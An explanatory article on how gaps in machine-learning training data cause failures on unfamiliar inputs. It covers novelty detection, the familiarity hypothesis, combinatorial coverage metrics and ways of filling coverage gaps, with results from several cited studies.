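# Finding and filling gaps in training data so that models fail less on unfamiliar inputs

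## Why do models fail on inputs that differ in a way the training data never varied?

Machine-learning models get their behaviour from examples rather than hand-written rules. To train a model to recognise lemons, engineers collect photographs, label each one with the answer they want, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, until its answers match the labels. A trained model usually does well on new inputs that resemble its examples, but it can do badly on inputs that don't, sometimes because of a difference that a person would hardly notice. Finding and filling gaps in training data means discovering which differences the examples lack and supplying them by altering existing data, generating more, or collecting more.

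Suppose a supermarket trains a model to recognise fruit at its self-checkout tills. Staff in one branch take ten thousand photographs of apples, bananas, lemons and tomatoes, each lying loose on the scale under the same white ceiling lamps. The model gets 99% right on a thousand photographs held back from training. Then the chain installs the till in a second branch, where the lamps are yellowish and customers leave the fruit in plastic bags, and the model makes many more errors. Taking another hundred thousand photographs of loose fruit in the first branch would be a waste of time, because none of them would show yellowish light or plastic bags.

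Lighting and packaging are dimensions of variation, which are properties that can differ between inputs. Coverage is how much of a dimension's range, or of the possible combinations of several dimensions, the training data contains. The supermarket's data covers only one lighting condition. A gap is a value, range or combination that can occur in use but is absent or very rare in training, and a novel input is one that falls in a gap. Distribution shift is broader and includes any difference between the mix of inputs in training and the mix in use. Much of it is harmless. If the second branch sells twice as many bananas, the mix shifts without any of the bananas becoming novel inputs.

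A model's overall accuracy can hide gaps in its training data. A till that recognises produce can be 98 percent accurate overall but very inaccurate on lemons in bags, so engineers also measure accuracy on a slice, a subset of inputs that share a describable property. Training data can also include each value separately but miss some combinations. The staff might have photographed bagged apples under white lamps and loose lemons under yellow ones, but never a bagged lemon under a yellow lamp. A model that still recognises that lemon shows compositional generalisation, which is correct behaviour on new combinations of values that each appeared separately in training. If every lemon in the photographs came in yellow netting, the netting is a spurious feature, one that goes with the label in training without determining it, and the model may misidentify a lemon without a net.

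Whether a particular gap matters depends on what the system is for. Engineers of safety-critical systems such as driverless cars list the conditions in which the system is meant to work, called its operational design domain. For a shop till that recognises fruit, the list might include four kinds of fruit, bagged or loose, indoors under any shop lamp. The till doesn't need to work under water, so a lack of underwater images in its training data doesn't matter.

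A bagged lemon is a known class under a new condition, but a quince is a new class. None of the model's four possible answers is "quince", so it outputs "lemon", quite possibly with a high probability. Researchers call a change of conditions covariate shift and the arrival of new classes semantic shift. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to separate two related fields. Open-set recognition concerns unseen classes, while out-of-distribution detection concerns either kind of shift.

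The distinction matters in practice because the two cases need opposite responses. The till should answer "lemon" for the bagged lemon, but should decline to answer and call an attendant for the quince. A single alarm for unusual input can't trigger both responses. In *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, Tematelewo (2024) argues that existing systems mostly handle one form of novelty, and introduces a benchmark of wildlife-camera photographs from the Serengeti that mixes several. The paper also includes a baseline system that detects a novelty, identifies its type and only then picks a response.

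Classes missing from the training data can make a classifier unusable. In a conference talk, *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) describes a classifier for freshwater insects, whose species counts biologists use to infer what pollutants have been in a stream. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 groups, and the classifier identified about 90 percent correctly. But the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect and the world about 76,000, and a net dragged through a stream also brings up leaves and rubbish. In 2011, the team's error rate in telling specimens of the 54 groups from everything else was around 20 percent. Dietterich judged the classifier unusable until somebody solved that problem.

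### Two features and a missing direction

The reason more of the same data doesn't help is easiest to see with two input numbers and no images at all. Let the true rule be

y = x₁ + 3x₂,

and let the model predict w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Training chooses the weights w₁ and w₂ that make the sum of squared errors on the examples as small as possible. When several choices do equally well, take the one with the smallest w₁² + w₂², known as the minimum-norm solution. The tie-break is less arbitrary than it looks. Gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction behind most training, arrives at exactly this solution if the weights start at zero.

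Now suppose x₂ is 0 in every training example, just as the lamps were white in every photograph. The examples then satisfy y = x₁, so w₁ must be 1. Any value of w₂ fits equally well because w₂ only multiplies zero, and the minimum-norm fit has weights (1, 0) and zero training error. On the input (1, 2), it predicts 1 instead of 7, and the error is the same 6 for every input with x₂ = 2. Adding more examples with x₂ = 0 doesn't reduce this error, however many there are, because they put no constraint on w₂.

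The mechanics of training tell the same story. Gradient descent changes w₂ by an amount proportional to the prediction error times x₂. With x₂ stuck at zero that product is zero, and w₂ stays wherever it started. Had it started at a random value, as weights in real networks do, the model would carry that random value into use, and two copies of it trained on identical data would disagree as soon as x₂ moved. (Such disagreement is one way to look for what the data leaves undetermined.)

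A gap is harder to spot when x₂ varies freely but always equals x₁. The examples then obey y = 4x₁, so any weights that add up to 4 fit them without error. Training picks the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is (2, 2) with a sum of 8, rather than the true weights (1, 3) with a sum of 10. The resulting model makes no mistakes on the training data or on held-back data from the same source, but it predicts 2 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the correct values are 1 and 3. Checking the coverage of each feature separately would not reveal the problem, because each is fully covered and the data lacks only combinations in which x₁ and x₂ differ. Nor could anyone tell from these examples whether x₂ matters at all, since a true rule of y = 4x₁ would produce the same data and the same fit.

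One added example is enough to correct each model. For the data where x₂ was always zero, adding the input (1, 2) with its answer 7 leaves (1, 3) as the only weights that fit. For the data where x₂ always equalled x₁, adding (1, 0) with its answer 1 does the same. Real labels are noisy, so in practice a few more examples are needed, but how many depends on the noise and hardly at all on the size of the original data set. Suppose the labels have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, and there are already so many examples with x₂ = x₁ that the sum of the weights is certain to be 4. Ten examples at (1, 0) then determine w₁ to within about 0.3, and another million with x₂ = x₁ would not make that estimate more precise.

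Image classifiers are more complex than the two-weight linear model above, so its behaviour may not fully carry over to them. A neural network computes in layers, and it represents each input as an embedding, the list of numbers in the last layer before the answer. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar linear case, in which each input combines a class signal with something unrelated to the label. The model maps the input to an embedding and classifies from that, and training penalises large weights. The best embedding then keeps only the direction that separates the classes, because keeping anything else would add weight without improving classification. If an input shifts at right angles to that direction, its embedding barely moves. The embedding may therefore hold no sign that conditions have changed, which is worse than an error alone. The model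 with weights (1, 0) behaves the same way. It outputs 1 for both (1, 0) and (1, 2), so the two inputs can't be told apart from the output alone.

They then looked for the effect in real networks by training ResNet-50, a standard image network, on eight data sets that each come from a single visual domain, such as colon-tissue slides, satellite pictures or food photographs. For each data set they computed the effective rank of the embeddings, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary. (Formally, it is the exponential of the entropy of the normalised eigenvalues of their covariance matrix.) Each embedding has 2,048 numbers, but the effective rank was 5.2 on colon tissue, which had six training classes, and 8.1 on satellite pictures, which had seven. The effective rank was close to the number of classes on six of the eight data sets.

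The most persuasive evidence comes from the two exceptions, photographs of rocks and of household waste, which vary a great deal within each class. The effective rank was about 62 times the number of classes for rocks and 13 times for household waste. Variation in the training data, even when irrelevant to the label, preserved directions in the embedding that were lost with uniform data. Eight data sets is a small sample, but the pattern matches the linear model's prediction. Broad earlier training gave little protection. When Yang and colleagues took a broadly trained network and trained it further on a single domain, its effective rank fell as training went on.

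### The familiarity hypothesis

It would help if a till that can't name a quince could at least flag it as unfamiliar. Most methods for doing this start from the features in the network's last layer, z₁, z₂ and so on. For each known class k, the network multiplies each feature by a weight specific to that class and adds the results to get a score called the logit, ℓₖ = Σⱼ wⱼₖzⱼ. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. The maximum-logit detector takes the largest logit before softmax and treats a low value as a sign of novelty. Another approach measures how far an input's embedding is from those of the known classes. The Mahalanobis distance measures this from the nearest class average, rescaling each direction by how much the training embeddings vary along it.

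Researchers usually evaluate novelty detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen novel input as more novel than a randomly chosen known one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

Measuring distance from known examples has worked badly as a way to detect novel inputs with deep networks. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that these networks detect the absence of familiar features, not novelty itself. In this explanation, training produces features that respond to image patches useful for telling the known classes apart. An object from an unseen class activates fewer of these features, so its embedding has a small norm and its logits are low. In one of the paper's experiments, most novel images landed near the centre of the embedding space, with the known classes farther out around them, so the novel images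 were inliers. On this account, a detector flags an elephant because the elephant's head fails to activate the features of known animals, while its trunk and tusks contribute nothing.

To see which features the model's prediction depends on, the researchers took photographs in which people had outlined the objects, blurred only the objects, and recorded how each feature's activation changed. If the activation fell, the feature must have been responding to the object and not the background. Features that responded to the object and had positive weight for the class accounted for most of the maximum logit.

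They also predicted that, if the signal is a shortage of familiar features, a score that uses only the features relevant to each class should beat a distance that counts all of them. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, they trained on six classes and treated the other four as novel. Maximum logit reached an AUROC of 0.883 and Mahalanobis distance 0.597. Maximum logit beat Mahalanobis distance on all five of their benchmarks, and on one of them Mahalanobis distance scored 0.454, worse than random guessing. But maximum softmax probability reached 0.878 on CIFAR-10, so the experiment is much stronger evidence against Mahalanobis distance than for logits in particular.

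Hiding part of a known object should also make it look novel, because it removes familiar features. The results support this. The AUROC for separating novel objects from known ones was 0.671 when the known objects were intact, and it fell to 0.540, close to the chance level of 0.5, when the researchers blurred them. This kind of detector can therefore barely tell a partly hidden known object from a novel one.

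People worry more about the opposite failure, in which a model treats a novel input as familiar. In Dietterich's example, a model classifies an elephant with wings as an elephant because all the familiar elephant features are present and the elephant score gives no weight to wings. When an image contains both a familiar object and a novel one, the familiar object produces a high maximum logit, so the model doesn't detect the novel one. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating objects first and scoring each separately, which helps only if the locating step also finds objects of unseen classes.

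The paper compares this failure to the results of an experiment on kittens. In 1970 Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper reported raising kittens that, from two weeks to five months of age, saw only vertical or only horizontal black-and-white stripes. The kittens were then nearly blind to lines at right angles to the ones they had grown up with. When an experimenter shook a rod held vertically, the kitten raised with vertical stripes chased it and the one raised with horizontal stripes ignored it. When the rod was held horizontally, they swapped roles. The experiment illustrates how a visual system can lack a dimension that was missing from its upbringing, but it is very weak evidence about artificial networks, and the paper offers it only as a parallel.

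### How the hypothesis has held up

The 2022 results came from networks that are small by current standards, and the hypothesis combines two claims that later work has separated. The first claim is that the class scores used by detectors respond to the absence of familiar features. The second is that the underlying networks' embeddings lack the information that would mark an input as novel.

*Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* (Garrepalli, 2022), from the same university, measures separately how much error comes from poor scoring and how much from information missing in the embeddings. Garrepalli trained an "oracle" classifier to tell known classes from novel ones using only the embeddings, and gave it labelled examples of the novel classes. No real system could have those examples, but the oracle's score shows roughly how much information the embeddings contain.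 On CIFAR-10, maximum logit scored 0.776 and the oracle scored 0.905 from the same embeddings. When Garrepalli retrained the network itself on all ten classes, the oracle reached 0.987. About 0.13 of the gap between 0.776 and 0.987 therefore came from poor scoring, and 0.08 from missing information. On CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, the three scores were 0.717, 0.789 and 0.809. Most of the recoverable loss again came from scoring, but the oracle stayed well below a perfect score even when the network was trained on every class.

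So the familiarity hypothesis described the detectors better than it described the networks. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2023) used a similar idea. It combined a familiarity score with a second score for the part of the input that the network's computation leaves unexplained, and this cut the number of missed anomalies by up to 40 percent on difficult benchmarks.

The most direct follow-up, *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025), traces the loss of information to the formula for the logit. Each class gives most features a weight near zero, because those features serve to recognise other classes. An unfamiliar object may strongly activate an unusual combination of features, but multiplying them by near-zero weights removes the evidence of that combination before the sum. For one class of ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes,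 the top logit averaged 8.96 for true members and 8.14 for the most confidently misclassified outsiders, which makes the two groups hard to separate. The paper's new score, which compares an input with its predicted class both before and after the weights are applied, averaged 0.647 for the members and 0.369 for the outsiders.

This score beat maximum logit across all five ImageNet networks and all four sets of unknown images. One of those sets, NINCO, contains images chosen to avoid any overlap with the ImageNet classes. On NINCO, combined accuracy over known and unknown images, using a threshold set in advance on other data, rose from 0.641 to 0.693 for ResNet-50 and from 0.723 to 0.788 for Hiera-H, a much newer network. On a related measure for ResNet-50, the unweighted features alone produced most of the improvement. Rabinowitz and colleagues also report that unknown inputs did not consistently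 have smaller features than known ones, the observation that had led to the familiarity hypothesis. Perhaps a network trained on a thousand classes has features that respond to most objects, while one trained on six does not.

Mahalanobis distance does not always perform poorly either; its performance depends on the kind of novelty in the test. When Yang and colleagues gave their single-domain networks images from a foreign domain, such as a satellite picture for the tissue classifier, Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.912 and maximum softmax probability only 0.810. On unseen classes from the same domain, the two were level, at 0.724 and 0.730. The result on foreign images is better than their theory would suggest, since it predicts that domain information nearly vanishes from the embedding. But in 28 of 30 runs on the data sets with collapsed embeddings, foreign images still left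 more of a trace outside the class directions than ordinary ones did. This may explain the result, because Mahalanobis distance magnifies low-variance directions and can pick up a faint trace that class scores ignore. Even with an AUROC of 0.912, the detector had to raise a false alarm on about a quarter of the ordinary images to catch 95 percent of the foreign ones. For unseen classes from the same domain, the false alarm rate was 70 percent.

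A small study from outside computer vision supports the same conclusion. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) concerns an electronic nose, a set of gas sensors that identifies plant-root diseases by smell. Mahalanobis distance, computed in a layer of just five numbers, reached an AUROC of 0.971, the best of all the methods compared and far ahead of softmax. Six well-separated classes and such a small layer make the task easy for a distance measure, so there is no reason to expect a similar figure on street scenes. But the result shows that distances in learned features can be useful.

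### Training on more than the task requires

If an embedding keeps only the variation that helped with its training task, one remedy is to train it on a task that requires more. Dietterich and Guyer tested this on CIFAR-100, with ten classes as known and ten as novel. A network trained on only the ten known classes detected novel images with an AUROC of 0.757. Adding the other 80 classes to the training data, each with its own label, raised this to 0.886. The detector still used only the logits of the ten known classes, so the extra classes can have helped only by changing the features and weights the network learned.

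Training on 80 more classes seems to have helped the network recognise familiar objects more than it helped it represent novel ones. Novel images still activated fewer features than known ones, and Mahalanobis distance, which should benefit from a richer embedding, scored only 0.588 after the extra training. The extra training did make more of the features specialised, so that they were active on few images.

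In a 2024 talk, Dietterich turned the idea into a general programme. He distinguishes what a system can represent, its "modeled universe", from what its designers know about and from the unbounded set of things that might happen. Ordinary supervised training limits the modeled universe to the task. He proposes widening it by training on all available data and adding to those data through augmentation and synthetic data. Augmentation makes new examples by changing existing ones, with the label kept or changed by a known rule; his list includes rotations, flips, pixel noise, and simulated snow and rain. Synthetic data come from a generative model or a simulator.

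His example is a driverless car encountering a Onewheel, an electric board with one fat wheel in the middle. He argues that a model trained on more varied data, even without Onewheels, would still find one novel but "should have the right features to represent it" and so to distinguish it from every known object. This is a more modest and plausible aim than covering everything, which no dataset will do. He presented no experiment in the talk to support the argument.

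Experiments by Yang and colleagues in 2026 support part of this. They applied Mahalanobis distance to the embeddings of DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a broad mix of images, and left its weights unchanged. The AUROC was 0.996 on foreign domains, with false alarms down to about 1 percent. On unseen classes within the domain it was 0.623, compared with 0.724 for the narrowly trained ResNet-50. Broad training supplied the variation needed to detect foreign domains almost perfectly, but it helped little in telling an unfamiliar tissue type from the familiar ones, presumably because slides of colon tissue look much alike compared with images in general.

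The researchers trained ResNet-50 on its usual task and, at the same time, to predict the part of DINOv2's embedding that is unrelated to the class labels. This detected unfamiliar inputs better than training on the usual task alone. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.912 to 0.956 on foreign domains and from 0.724 to 0.776 on unseen classes. The researchers still call the detection of unseen classes within one domain largely unsolved, which is consistent with the AUROC of only 0.776.

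Adding extra classes to the training data is riskier at scale than results with CIFAR-100 suggested. van den Bergh and colleagues compared several ways of training with images from classes that the system is not meant to recognise. They used four known classes from CIFAR-10 and either 10 or 50 extra classes from CIFAR-100. Every method that used the extra images improved, by up to 5.9 percentage points on a measure that combines correct classification with correct rejection, and 50 extra classes helped more than 10. On ImageNet, the advantage disappeared for some methods, and it reversed where the extra classes closely resembled the known ones.

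The harm came from methods that push the features of extra images towards zero or train the network to be undecided about them. If an extra class looks like a known class, these methods have the same effect on the known class. The researchers reproduced this effect on handwritten characters by choosing extra characters that resemble the digits 1 and 9. With those methods, the network correctly accepted and classified between 58 and 89 percent of the 1s, depending on the scoring rule, compared with more than 96 percent for the digits without lookalikes. Adding one output for "unknown" and training the network to use it for all the extra images avoided the problem. With a suitable scoring rule, this simple method gained as much as 8.3 points on the hardest ImageNet test.

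Dietterich and Guyer's method differs from these because it gave each of the 80 extra classes its own label. The network then has to learn to tell a quince from a pear as well as from a lemon, whereas a single "unknown" output only requires it to tell both from lemons. The 2026 comparison did not include separate labels, so it remains unclear whether they would still be worth the extra effort with a thousand known classes.

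## How can coverage be measured when the dimensions are known?

If engineers can name the dimensions that matter in advance, they can find gaps in their training data by counting examples. They divide each dimension into a few values, label every example with its values, and look for values or combinations with too few examples.

The list of factors comes from the operational design domain. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024) summarises guidance on doing this for ships that navigate themselves, written by the UK's measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory. The training images should come from the ship's operational design domain and vary in illumination, background and whether something blocks the view. Pictures from the Antarctic may be poor training data for a ship in warm seas, because the vessels, the light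 and the image quality all differ. The ship's needs also determine how finely to divide a factor. It may be enough to classify a distant vessel as extremely large, while a nearby one needs a more exact type.

Suppose the engineers settle on six factors: vessel type, distance, light, weather, background, and how much of the vessel is hidden. They divide each into four values. For light, these are day, dusk, night and low sun. Distance is continuous, so they have to choose cut-offs, and bad ones can hide a gap. If the farthest band is "over two kilometres", a thousand images taken at 2.1 kilometres will fill it, and nobody will notice that there are none at ten.

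The usual measure of what the data contains is t-way combinatorial coverage. A t-way combination is a choice of t factors with a value for each, such as "night and fog" for t = 2. Coverage is the share of all possible t-way combinations that appear at least once in the data D:

CCₜ(D) = (t-way combinations that appear in D) ÷ (t-way combinations that are possible).

With six factors of four values each, the number of possible combinations grows quickly with t.

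| t | Ways to choose the factors | Ways to fill them in | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 2 | 15 | 16 | 240 |
| 3 | 20 | 64 | 1,280 |
| 6 | 1 | 4,096 | 4,096 |

One image contains 15 pairs and 20 triples, but only one full combination. A few dozen well-chosen images can therefore cover all 240 pairs, while covering every full combination takes at least 4,096. (Whether a model needs all of them is a separate question.)

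The measure comes from software testing. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) cites research attributing most software faults to interactions between two, three or four components. Testers therefore rarely go beyond small combinations. A test suite can cover most pairs but far fewer of the larger combinations. In one example listed by NIST, the US standards agency, tests of spacecraft control software covered 94.0 percent of pairs, 83.1 percent of triples, 66.8 percent of four-way combinations and 53.6 percent of five-way ones.

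A single test is usually enough to reveal that a combination of inputs crashes a program, but one image of a foggy night among a million training images may have no noticeable effect on a model's weights. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore measure how often each combination appears, not just whether it does. In a pilot study with several classical learning algorithms on one public data set, they found that uneven frequencies could raise performance as well as lower it, and that adding more data did not always remove the effect. Standard estimates of feature importance did not predict which imbalances would affect performance. So frequency counts show where data is scarce, but engineers still have to test whether the model does worse there.

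The same combinations can be used to choose test images. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) does this for an object detector, picking images so that every pair, triple or four-way combination of listed properties appears. Images chosen to cover larger combinations resembled the training data less. Such a test set is good for finding failures, but its error rate does not estimate the error rate in ordinary use, where rare combinations appear less often.

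### Does low coverage predict errors?

Operational data may never contain every possible combination, so for many purposes it is more useful to compare two data sets with each other. Set-difference coverage is the share of combinations in one set, T, that are absent from another, S:

SDCCₜ(T, S) = (combinations in T but not in S) ÷ (combinations in T).

If S is the training data and T is the data the model receives in use, a value of 0 means that S contains every combination found in T, and a value of 1 means that it contains none of them.

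In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022), Cody, Lanus and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, the amount of ink, and a "region". To define the regions, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and divided a two-dimensional map of the compressed images into 25 squares. They then calculated set-difference coverage for pairs of factor values, in both directions between the training and test sets.

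| Rotation | Accuracy | Upright pairs absent from rotated data | Rotated pairs absent from upright data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 30° | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 45° | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 60° | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 75° | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 90° | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

The last column measures gaps in the training data, and its values hardly change while accuracy collapses. Cody and colleagues emphasise that accuracy falls steadily as the values in the third column rise, but those values show that the data has shifted without identifying anything missing from training.

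Results for individual images are more encouraging. At 45 degrees, the network got 49 percent of images right when the training data contained all of an image's pairs, but only 18 percent when at least one pair was missing. Engineers could therefore use missing pairs to pick out hard test images. However, at 90 degrees about two-thirds of the images had no missing pair, and the network got only 21 percent of those right. Coverage missed these failures because rotation, which caused them, wasn't on the list of factors. The region factor served as a partial proxy for rotation, and when the researchers left it out, coverage had no correlation with error.

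They also compared a network trained on 9,000 digits rotated by 15 degrees with one trained on 12,000 digits at 0, 15 and 30 degrees. On digits rotated by 30, 45 and 60 degrees, the number of images with a missing pair fell from 1,337 to 232 out of 30,000. But nearly all of the overall improvement came from images without a missing pair, which the measure already counted as covered. Accuracy on those images rose from 0.75 to 0.85. The broader training data clearly helped, though the extra 3,000 images may have helped too.

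Later work found that the measure's usefulness depends heavily on the data. Cody and Freeman studied six small data sets, on subjects such as wine, yeast and breast cancer, and compared the coverage of correctly and incorrectly classified test examples. They then used metric learning to transform the inputs so that different classes lie farther apart, before dividing the inputs into discrete values. They tested each data set with pairs, triples and four-way combinations, for a total of 18 cases. The best of three metric-learning methods separated errors from correct answers better than the original features in 10 cases, equally well in 5 and worse in 3, all from the data set on rice.

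There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. First, Cody and Freeman learned the transformations from all the data, including the labels of the test examples, which nobody would have in advance. Second, they measured what share of the training combinations was absent from each group of test examples, and a smaller group will lack more of them whatever it contains. A wine classifier with 85 percent accuracy makes about 5 errors on 36 test wines, and the 5 misclassified wines can't include as many combinations as the 31 classified correctly. Some difference would appear even if the errors were random.

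### Finding the largest gaps

A full list of missing combinations soon becomes too long to read, and most of it is repetition. If the supermarket has no photographs taken under yellow lamps, it also has none of lemons, bags, or lemons in bags under those lamps. With four fruits and two kinds of packaging, that one omission adds 15 entries to the list.

*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) reduces such a list to its most general entries. A pattern fixes the values of some factors and leaves the others open. It is uncovered if fewer than a threshold number of examples match it. An uncovered pattern is maximal if leaving any one of its fixed factors open would make it covered. In the supermarket, "yellow lamp" is the only maximal uncovered pattern, and it replaces all 15 entries.

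The researchers applied this to COMPAS, a data set of 6,889 people with criminal records that the news organisation ProPublica published while investigating racial bias in risk scores. They used four factors (sex, age band, race and marital status) and a threshold of ten people. Every value of each factor met the threshold on its own, so checking one factor at a time would have found no gaps. But there were 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of which involved only two factors. One of these was widowed Hispanic people. The data contained only two, and both were repeat offenders.

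To see how a gap affects predictions, the researchers trained a decision tree, a simple model that applies a series of tests to each case, to predict who had reoffended. When the training data contained no Hispanic women, the model's accuracy on Hispanic women was below 50 percent, and it improved as the researchers added up to 80 of them back. Overall accuracy stayed at 76 percent throughout, so it did not reveal the problem. The test group had only 20 women, so each one counts for five percentage points and the exact shape of the improvement is uncertain.

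The same kind of gap harmed one group less than another. When each group was missing from the training data, accuracy was 39 percent on women of "other races" and 59 percent on men of "other races". Asudeh and colleagues attribute the difference to the men behaving more like the people who remained in the data, a similarity that counting examples can't reveal.

The researchers suggest a threshold of around 30 examples, partly because survey researchers recommend 20 to 50 people for each minor subgroup, and partly because the accuracy curve for Hispanic women flattened at around 40. That may be reasonable for a decision tree with four inputs, but the same number is unlikely to suit a neural network trained on photographs. A person also has to remove patterns that never or rarely occur, such as teenagers with graduate degrees. The computation is hard in the worst case, because the number of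 maximal uncovered patterns can grow exponentially with the number of factors. Fifteen yes-or-no properties allow 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, patterns. The researchers' search algorithms handled a million Airbnb listings with that many properties, while checking every pattern did not finish within their time limit.

For image classifiers, the most useful pairs often combine a class with a visual property. *Coverage-Aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (Ahammed, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines class–concept coverage as the share of a class's training images that show a given concept, such as the share of photographs of one bird species that show a red belly. The paper reports coverage below 0.05 for 26.9 percent of pairs in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and 33.9 percent in Derm7pt, a set of skin-lesion images with a dermatologists' checklist.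 In CUB, which has photographs of 200 bird species, coverage was below 0.05 for 67.2 percent of pairs, and 53.9 percent of pairs had no examples.

Many of the empty pairs presumably reflect facts about birds, such as that crows don't have red bellies, so these figures don't mean that two-thirds of the bird data is missing. The cut-off also corresponds to different numbers of photographs in different data sets. CUB has about 30 training photographs per species, so coverage below 0.05 means at most one photograph, while in CelebA it could still mean hundreds.

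Ahammed and colleagues also tested whether networks represent rare pairs less well. They trained a simple classifier to detect each concept from the network's features, and scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false detections. With a network trained only on the main task, the best-covered quarter of pairs scored higher than the worst-covered quarter by 0.087 on CelebA, 0.030 on CUB and 0.051 on Derm7pt. Rare pairs may also be harder, so they removed training evidence for selected pairs in CUB. With their own training method, which shares information between related classes and concepts, the score was 0.679 with all the evidence and 0.682 with none. At zero coverage, this method scored 0.017 higher than ordinary concept training, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero. The experiment suggests that a network can often represent a pair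 well without examples of it, if it has seen the class and the concept separately. It gives little support to the claim that low coverage itself causes the lower scores.

### Labelling images automatically

All of this counting requires labels, and few image collections record whether each picture shows rain or dusk. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the American software company Kitware, describes a way to produce the labels with a vision-language model, a network trained to match pictures with text. The method is intended for people who test a finished model without access to its training data. They have only a test set, which may have the same gaps as the training data.

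The method uses two short descriptions for each factor, such as one of a daytime picture and one of a night-time picture. A vision-language model turns each image and description into an embedding, and the image gets the label of the description whose embedding is closer to its own. Tests covered eight such factors, including weather, season and blur, on wildlife-camera pictures and on street scenes from BDD100k, a driving data set. Both sets were deliberately limited to 100 night images, alongside 864 day images for the wildlife cameras and 1,000 for the street scenes. The "night" labels had a precision and recall of 95 percent on the wildlife pictures and 98 percent on the street scenes, so they were nearly always right and missed few night images. Weather was harder to label. For rain, precision was 78 percent and recall was 72 percent.

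Most factors won't affect a given model, so Hashemi and colleagues next check which ones show up in its embedding. They sort the images into six clusters by their embeddings and calculate what fraction of the images with a given label fall into a single cluster. "Night" had the highest figure in both datasets, at 79 percent on the wildlife pictures and 81 percent on the street scenes. The next highest were "winter" at 60 percent and "rain" at 50 percent. Small groups of images fit into one cluster more easily than large groups, so rare labels tend to score higher. The researchers consider this useful because rare conditions are the most likely to need attention, but it means a high score alone doesn't prove that a factor matters.

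To fill the gap, they use an image-editing model that turns day pictures into night ones while keeping the animals, cars and roads in place. Drift, the distance from real night pictures in the embedding, was 0.104 for the edited wildlife pictures and 0.290 for the unedited day ones. For the street scenes, it was 0.122 and 0.514. They also calculate the radius needed to include 20 neighbours around each night image, which should shrink as the region fills up. When edited night pictures replaced the day pictures in the comparison, the radius fell from 3.342 to 3.115 on the wildlife data and from 0.334 to 0.255 on the street scenes.

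The final experiment shows why a gap in the test set matters. The researchers trained one model on day images only and another on day and night images, then scored both on three versions of the test set. (The scores are F1 for detecting whether a wildlife picture contains an animal, and mean average precision for finding objects in street scenes. Both run from 0 to 1.)

| Test set | Wildlife: day-only model | Wildlife: day-and-night model | Street: day-only model | Street: day-and-night model |
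|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with few night images | 0.705 | 0.694 | 0.467 | 0.462 |
| With edited night images added | 0.591 | 0.642 | 0.403 | 0.417 |
| With real night images added | 0.603 | 0.645 | 0.427 | 0.443 |

The day-only model scored slightly higher on the original test sets, so a tester would have chosen it. On real night pictures from the wildlife cameras, it scored 0.073 and the other model scored 0.445. The original test set had so few night images that this near-total failure barely affected the average. Adding the edited pictures reversed the ranking, which then matched the ranking on real night pictures, although the margin on street scenes was small.

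A serious limitation of the method is that it can't create a reliable test for a condition that nobody has photographed. Hashemi and colleagues trained the editing model on real day and night images from the same data sets, and they also needed real night images to measure drift. The method can still enlarge a small sample of a condition or bring a condition from one collection into another.

The drift check can also mislead. When the researchers swapped the two editing models, so that the one trained on wildlife pictures edited the street scenes, drift rose to 0.949, worse than for unedited day pictures. Yet the two street models scored 0.366 and 0.409 on these images, close to their 0.354 and 0.411 on real night scenes. A tester who relied on drift would have thrown away images that gave nearly the right scores. On the wildlife data, however, the swap did distort the results. The day-only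 model scored 0.282 on the mismatched night pictures, which made it look far better at night than it was.

### Why one diversity score is not enough

Coverage can also be measured without labels, by how widely the images spread in an embedding. *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, part of the documentation for DataEval, the open-source toolkit that Hashemi and colleagues used, describes two approaches.

One method finds isolated images by measuring the distance from each image to its k-th nearest neighbour. In the fixed version, the user calculates the radius within which an image would have about 2k neighbours if the data were spread evenly, and counts an image as uncovered if it has fewer than k within it. The adaptive version flags a set percentage of images, those with the largest distances, so it flags some even in a data set without gaps. Both versions examine only existing images, so they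 can find an isolated night picture but can't detect that night pictures are missing altogether.

The other approach uses the covariance spectrum, which is the amount of variation along each independent direction of the embedding. DataEval uses the spectrum to calculate an effective number of dimensions, much as Yang and colleagues calculated effective rank, and divides that number by the total number of dimensions. Its documentation gives the example of vehicle photographs from a city, a suburb and the countryside, all taken in daylight. Each of the three regions is well filled, so the nearest-neighbour method finds no problem, but the images occupy few dimensions, so the spectrum score is low.

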